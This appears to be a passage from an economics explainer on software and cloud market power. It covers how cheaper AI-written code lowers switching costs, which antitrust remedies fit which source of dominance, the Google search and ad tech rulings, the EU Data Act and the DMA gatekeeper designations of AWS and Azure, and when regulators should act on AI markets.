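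There is little evidence from 2026 that cheap code has already changed who sells software. If it had, prices would probably be falling and established firms would be reporting weaker results. Microsoft beat analysts' expectations in the third quarter, and revenue from its cloud service Azure grew by 48%. But the effect would show up late at giants like Microsoft, because they sell far more than code. Small companies with simple programs that customers can easily describe to an agent would feel the pressure first. Most firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had not yet noticed much difference from AI, so many companies had yet to see the savings.

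Agents may do more to open markets by making it cheaper to switch suppliers. In the CUDA example, adapting a company's software to another chip cost $40 million. If agents cut that to $4 million, a company that spends $10 million a year on chips would recover the cost in 16 months instead of 13 years, and Nvidia's market power over its smaller customers would weaken considerably. In the cloud example, a switching cost of $400,000 let the old provider charge 8% more than its rivals. If rewriting programs accounted for $250,000 of that and agents did it for $25,000, the old provider could charge only 3.5% more. The customer would still have to pay to test the new system and run both systems for a while.

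Other barriers would remain even if code cost nothing. Free code wouldn't bring a new messaging service its first users or give another bank MYbank's payment records.

Trust may become a larger barrier as programs become easier to make. A company choosing payroll software can't easily tell whether a new product will calculate taxes correctly, keep salaries private and still exist in five years. When there were few products, spending $100 million on one was a sign that a firm meant to stay in business. If anyone can produce a convincing program in a week, buyers lose that sign and have more reason to choose a name they know. A new firm can reassure buyers with outside security audits, insurance or a guarantee to pay for mistakes, but each is a fixed cost that is easier to bear with many customers.

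## Which remedies fit which source of market power?

A payroll start-up can pay for a security audit to win buyers' trust, but only a court or regulator can make a larger rival share its data or connect its network. An order that targets the wrong source of market power may not weaken the leading firm, and it can also raise costs or make the product worse.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What protects the leader | Remedy that fits | Remedy that would miss |
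|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Selling rivals access to the costly part, or capping the price | Splitting the firm, which duplicates the fixed cost |
| A network effect | Connecting the networks | Splitting the network, which makes it less useful |
| Switching costs | Easy transfer of data and programs, and no exit fees | Splitting the firm, whose customers would be just as stuck |
| A data feedback loop | Sharing the data, if more data still improves the product a lot | Easier switching, since the rival's product is still worse |
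| Control of distribution | Limits on exclusive deals and bundling | Sharing data with a rival that nobody tries |

Suppose a program costs $100 million a year to keep up to date. If a court splits its maker into two companies, each with a copy of the code, both have to pay for updates, which adds $100 million a year to the total cost. In Sutton's basic model, two equal firms each earn a quarter of what buyers spend, before fixed costs. If buyers spend $300 million a year, that is $75 million each, which doesn't cover the updates, so one firm leaves the market and the monopoly returns.

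If buyers spend $1.6 billion, each firm earns $400 million, and lower prices may well be worth the duplicated cost. But a market that large has room for a second firm even if a court does not intervene. If no second firm has entered, something other than scale is probably keeping competitors out, and the court should address that instead.

Splitting a browser from a search engine differs from splitting the search engine itself, because nobody has to build a second search engine. The only loss is the savings from running the two products together, and the split makes sense when a firm uses one product to protect the other.

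Splitting a network does more damage. In the messaging example, each user gains $1 for every million other people on the service. Cutting a service with 60 million users into two unconnected halves lowers its value from $60 to $30 a user, a loss of $1.8 billion, and people would then drift toward whichever half became larger. If the law instead makes the leader exchange messages with its competitors, users keep all their contacts and can choose the better app. But every service must then support the same message format, which can slow down new features.

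The effect of a remedy for switching costs depends on how much of the cost it removes. In the cloud example, a switching cost of $400,000 lets the provider charge 8% more than an equally good rival. If $10,000 of that cost is a fee for moving data out, banning the fee lowers the premium only to 7.8%. Common standards that halved the $250,000 cost of rewriting programs would lower the premium to 5.5%.

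Lower switching costs can also make providers less generous to new customers. A provider that expects to collect an extra $80,000 a year for five years from a locked-in customer can afford to offer up to $400,000 in free credits to win that customer. If customers can leave easily, the provider expects less extra revenue and offers smaller credits. A rule that lowers switching costs therefore does the most good in a mature market, where most customers have already signed up and spent their credits.

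A lead that comes only from automation seldom needs a remedy, because rivals can usually buy similar tools.

### Google's search remedies

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. He announced six-year remedies in September 2025 and settled the details that December.

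| What Google must do | When this would help |
|---|---|
| Sign no exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome or its AI assistant Gemini | If its lead comes from control of distribution |
| Renew default contracts every year | If rivals could win the defaults but rarely get a chance to bid |
| Give qualified rivals some of its data on what users search for and click | If its lead comes from a data feedback loop |
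| Give them part of its index of the web, and sell them search results for a time | If its lead comes from scale, since building an index is a fixed cost |

Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement. He thought ending the payments could badly hurt the companies that receive them, and he gave weight to the new competition from AI chatbots.

Limiting default contracts to one year may change little as long as Google can still pay for them. Suppose being the default search engine on a phone earns Google $50 a year in advertising per user but would earn Microsoft only $30, because Google has more advertisers. Microsoft can bid up to $30, so Google wins by paying slightly more and keeps almost $20 per user. Microsoft can bid again the next year, but it will lose again unless its advertising business catches up.

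Banning the payments might not dislodge Google either. Many phone makers would probably keep it as the default for free, since most users like it, and Google would then keep the whole $50. The better argument for a ban is that it would give phone makers more reason to promote a competitor or build their own search engines. Selling Chrome would have raised a similar problem, because the new owner could have sold the default back to Google.

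The data-sharing order probably matters more for start-ups than for Microsoft. Allcott and colleagues concluded that sharing Google's click and query data with Microsoft may have only limited effects on market shares. But a search engine with no such data has far more to gain, and an AI company building its own search engine is closer to that position than Bing.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the verdict overturned and argues that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. Enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes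 the states' argument that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. Both sides are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the order.

In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia also declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, which runs tools for placing ads on websites. She instead imposed rules that limit how far Google can favor its own services (Law360, *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but left it with the means to do so again. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government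 in both cases.

The case for making Google sell part of its business is stronger in advertising technology than in search. If Google favors its own advertising tools because it owns several linked ones, selling one removes the motive, while conduct rules leave it in place and need constant supervision. In search, much of Google's lead comes from habit and people preferring its results, and selling off another part of the company would affect neither.

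### Britain's turn from cloud to business software

The CMA's cloud inquiry recommended investigating AWS and Microsoft under Britain's newer regime for digital markets. In 2026 the CMA postponed those investigations, accepted commitments from both firms on their cloud services, and chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead.

If an investigation under that regime ends in a designation, the CMA can impose rules on the firm and fine it for breaking them. The CMA postponed its cloud investigations, so for now it can't use this power over AWS and Azure. Commitments can take effect sooner, and they may be enough if the problem is a few obstacles to leaving. If providers keep customers mainly because each cloud has its own databases and commands, commitments will help only if they cover those too.

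Investigating business software makes sense if Microsoft wins cloud customers through its licenses. In the earlier example, Microsoft charged AWS $40 for a database that cost its own cloud customers $30, so AWS could not match Azure's price without a loss. A rule requiring equal prices would let AWS compete on equal terms, but Microsoft could comply by raising the price for its own customers to $40. The CMA would therefore have to look at how high the prices are, as well as the difference between them.

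Even a well-designed licensing rule would not reduce AWS's market power, because AWS doesn't depend on selling Windows or Office. It would probably change Microsoft's cloud share only gradually, since Google gained share under the same license terms as AWS.

### The EU Data Act

The Data Act is the European law aimed most directly at switching costs in cloud computing. It entered into force in January 2024, and most of it has applied since September 2025. Until January 12, 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than the move costs the provider. After that date, it may not charge for switching, including for moving the data out.

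A company that uses two clouds at once gets less protection, because its provider may still charge for data sent to the other cloud, but only at cost. In the earlier example, a program that reads 100,000 gigabytes from another cloud every month costs the company $120,000 a year in fees. If sending the data costs the provider 1 cent a gigabyte, the bill falls to $12,000. For a company with a $1 million cloud budget, saving $108,000 every year is worth much more than avoiding a single $10,000 exit fee.

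The law also deals with technical obstacles. Providers must not obstruct data exports, must help transfer a customer's applications and other digital assets, and must support the move in good faith (Unekbas 2026, *Why Use the Digital Markets Act for Cloud?*). When Unekbas wrote in May, the European Commission had not yet produced the planned EU Cloud Rulebook, which is meant to make switching easier.

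Computer Weekly's opinion article *Where next for cloud market regulation in Europe?* points out that the Data Act does not cover licensing practices, committed spending agreements or cloud credits. The licensing gap matters most if Microsoft's licenses are a main cause of its market position. The CMA found no current harm from committed spending discounts or free credits, so omitting them may matter little.

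The Data Act's switching rules cover every cloud provider, whatever its size, so a customer can leave a small French provider for AWS as easily as the other way round. Such rules help whichever provider has the better offer, which may well be the market leader. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and stayed there until 2025, according to *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many customers who leave AWS may go to Google rather than to a European provider.

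### The EU designates AWS and Azure as gatekeepers

On December 8, 2026, the European Commission brought AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a stricter law that applies only to companies it designates as "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers. They are the first cloud services on the list. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the reasons:

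- AWS and Azure are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades.
- Businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail depend on them to reach consumers.
- The size and breadth of the two clouds create strong dependence, and their proprietary features make switching difficult.
- Heavy investment in AI services reinforces all this.

This reasoning is mostly about switching costs, with scale and breadth as supporting points. The notice does not mention network effects, which fits the evidence that AWS lost market share while its rivals grew.

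Neither AWS nor Azure met the DMA's usual numerical test, which includes 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers a year in the EU. Cloud providers sell mostly through company contracts, so individual users are hard to count (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission used another route in the law, which lets it weigh size, lock-in and switching costs.

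Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply with the EU's gatekeeper rules. They must let customers transfer their data continuously and in real time, and let users switch between the software services offered on their clouds. They also can't use information from services they host to compete with those services, or disproportionately penalize customers for ending their contracts (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual sales for breaking the rules, and up to 20% for repeat offenses.

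Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft criticized the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). A Commission spokesman had said earlier that Google was less important in the European market for now, according to Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations*. The Open Markets Institute also calls for the Commission to investigate Google in *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*, because Google's cloud supports its power in AI, search and video.

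Microsoft has a point, since any large cloud with proprietary features can lock customers in. But Google's growth is poor evidence of lock-in, because it comes largely from winning new business, and lock-in harms existing customers.

Amazon argued in June that the Data Act already regulates cloud services and that a second layer of rules would hurt investment. Unekbas makes the point about overlap more carefully, arguing that the Data Act was written for the problem the Commission describes, so the Commission should first show why it isn't enough. CSIS adds that the DMA was designed for consumer platforms, whereas cloud providers sell mostly to businesses. It also notes that national authorities enforce the Data Act while the Commission enforces the DMA, and it wants the Commission to give the Data Act, the newer law, time to work.

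CSIS also warns that complying with both laws could strengthen the leaders, since AWS and Microsoft can bear the cost more easily than European firms. This objection applies more to the Data Act, which imposes costs on everyone, than to the DMA, which imposes them only on designated firms. CSIS thinks the Commission is unlikely to designate SAP or Deutsche Telekom.

A more serious doubt is whether the DMA fits cloud computing. Few of its duties were written with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether they suit the market, as The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports. The Commission has therefore designated the firms before deciding whether the duties work. The real-time data transfer rule could help a company that runs two clouds side by side, but a company that leaves a provider would still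 have to rewrite any program built around that provider's database. In the cloud example, that rewriting made up more than half the cost of leaving.

### Should regulators wait before acting on AI?

The Commission also plans to extend the DMA's reach in AI, as Jacobs writes in *EU is considering new rules for cloud and AI*. Regulators elsewhere must also decide when to act.

The argument for waiting to impose remedies is that early diagnoses of AI markets have repeatedly been wrong. A rule written in 2023 to restrain OpenAI would have targeted a company whose share of businesses' spending on language models nearly halved over the next two years anyway. Requiring competing services to connect can also lock in a technical format before anyone knows which one is best. CSIS cites a study which found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of advanced language model releases in the EU for regulatory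 reasons, so even well-meant rules can have drawbacks for users.

The argument for acting early is that lawsuits take years and some markets are hard to reopen. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 and was still arguing over the remedies six years later. By the time of the verdict, many people had used Google for most of their lives, and Cliqz, a German search engine that might have used Google's data, had long since closed. The FTC challenged purchases Meta made in 2012 and 2014, but lost because the judge required it to show that Meta had a monopoly in 2025.

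The Google case also supports waiting, however. While the lawyers argued, ChatGPT gained more than a billion users without Google's data or defaults.

A simple comparison of expected costs shows when early action is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the market closes if nobody acts, L the harm to users if it does, and C the cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. If early action always keeps the market open and late action comes too late, a regulator should act early when:

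p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a closed market would cost users $5 billion and an unnecessary rule would cost $1 billion. Acting early is then worthwhile if the chance of the market closing is above about 17%. For a break-up that would waste $10 billion if unnecessary, the chance has to be above 67%.

The best time to act therefore depends on the remedy. Letting people export an assistant's memory of them is a small burden on developers, and a regulator can drop the rule if nobody uses it. The rule would also be easier to impose before each assistant has stored years of conversations in its own format. Limits on exclusive deals are similarly light and easy to drop, and Mehta's order already applies them to Gemini, although ChatGPT still has far more users. A break-up is hard to undo, and leading AI models lose their customers within months, so the evidence so far is far too weak to justify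 one for model developers.

Rules on bundling an assistant with an office suite are harder to time, because the harm appears only after separate sellers have left. If a regulator waits for higher prices, there may be no rival left to protect, but banning the bundle at once takes away a discount. As a compromise, the regulator could require the suite's maker to sell a version without the assistant at a lower price. In the earlier example, a $5 discount for leaving out the assistant would let the start-up charge just under $10, enough to cover its $6 cost.
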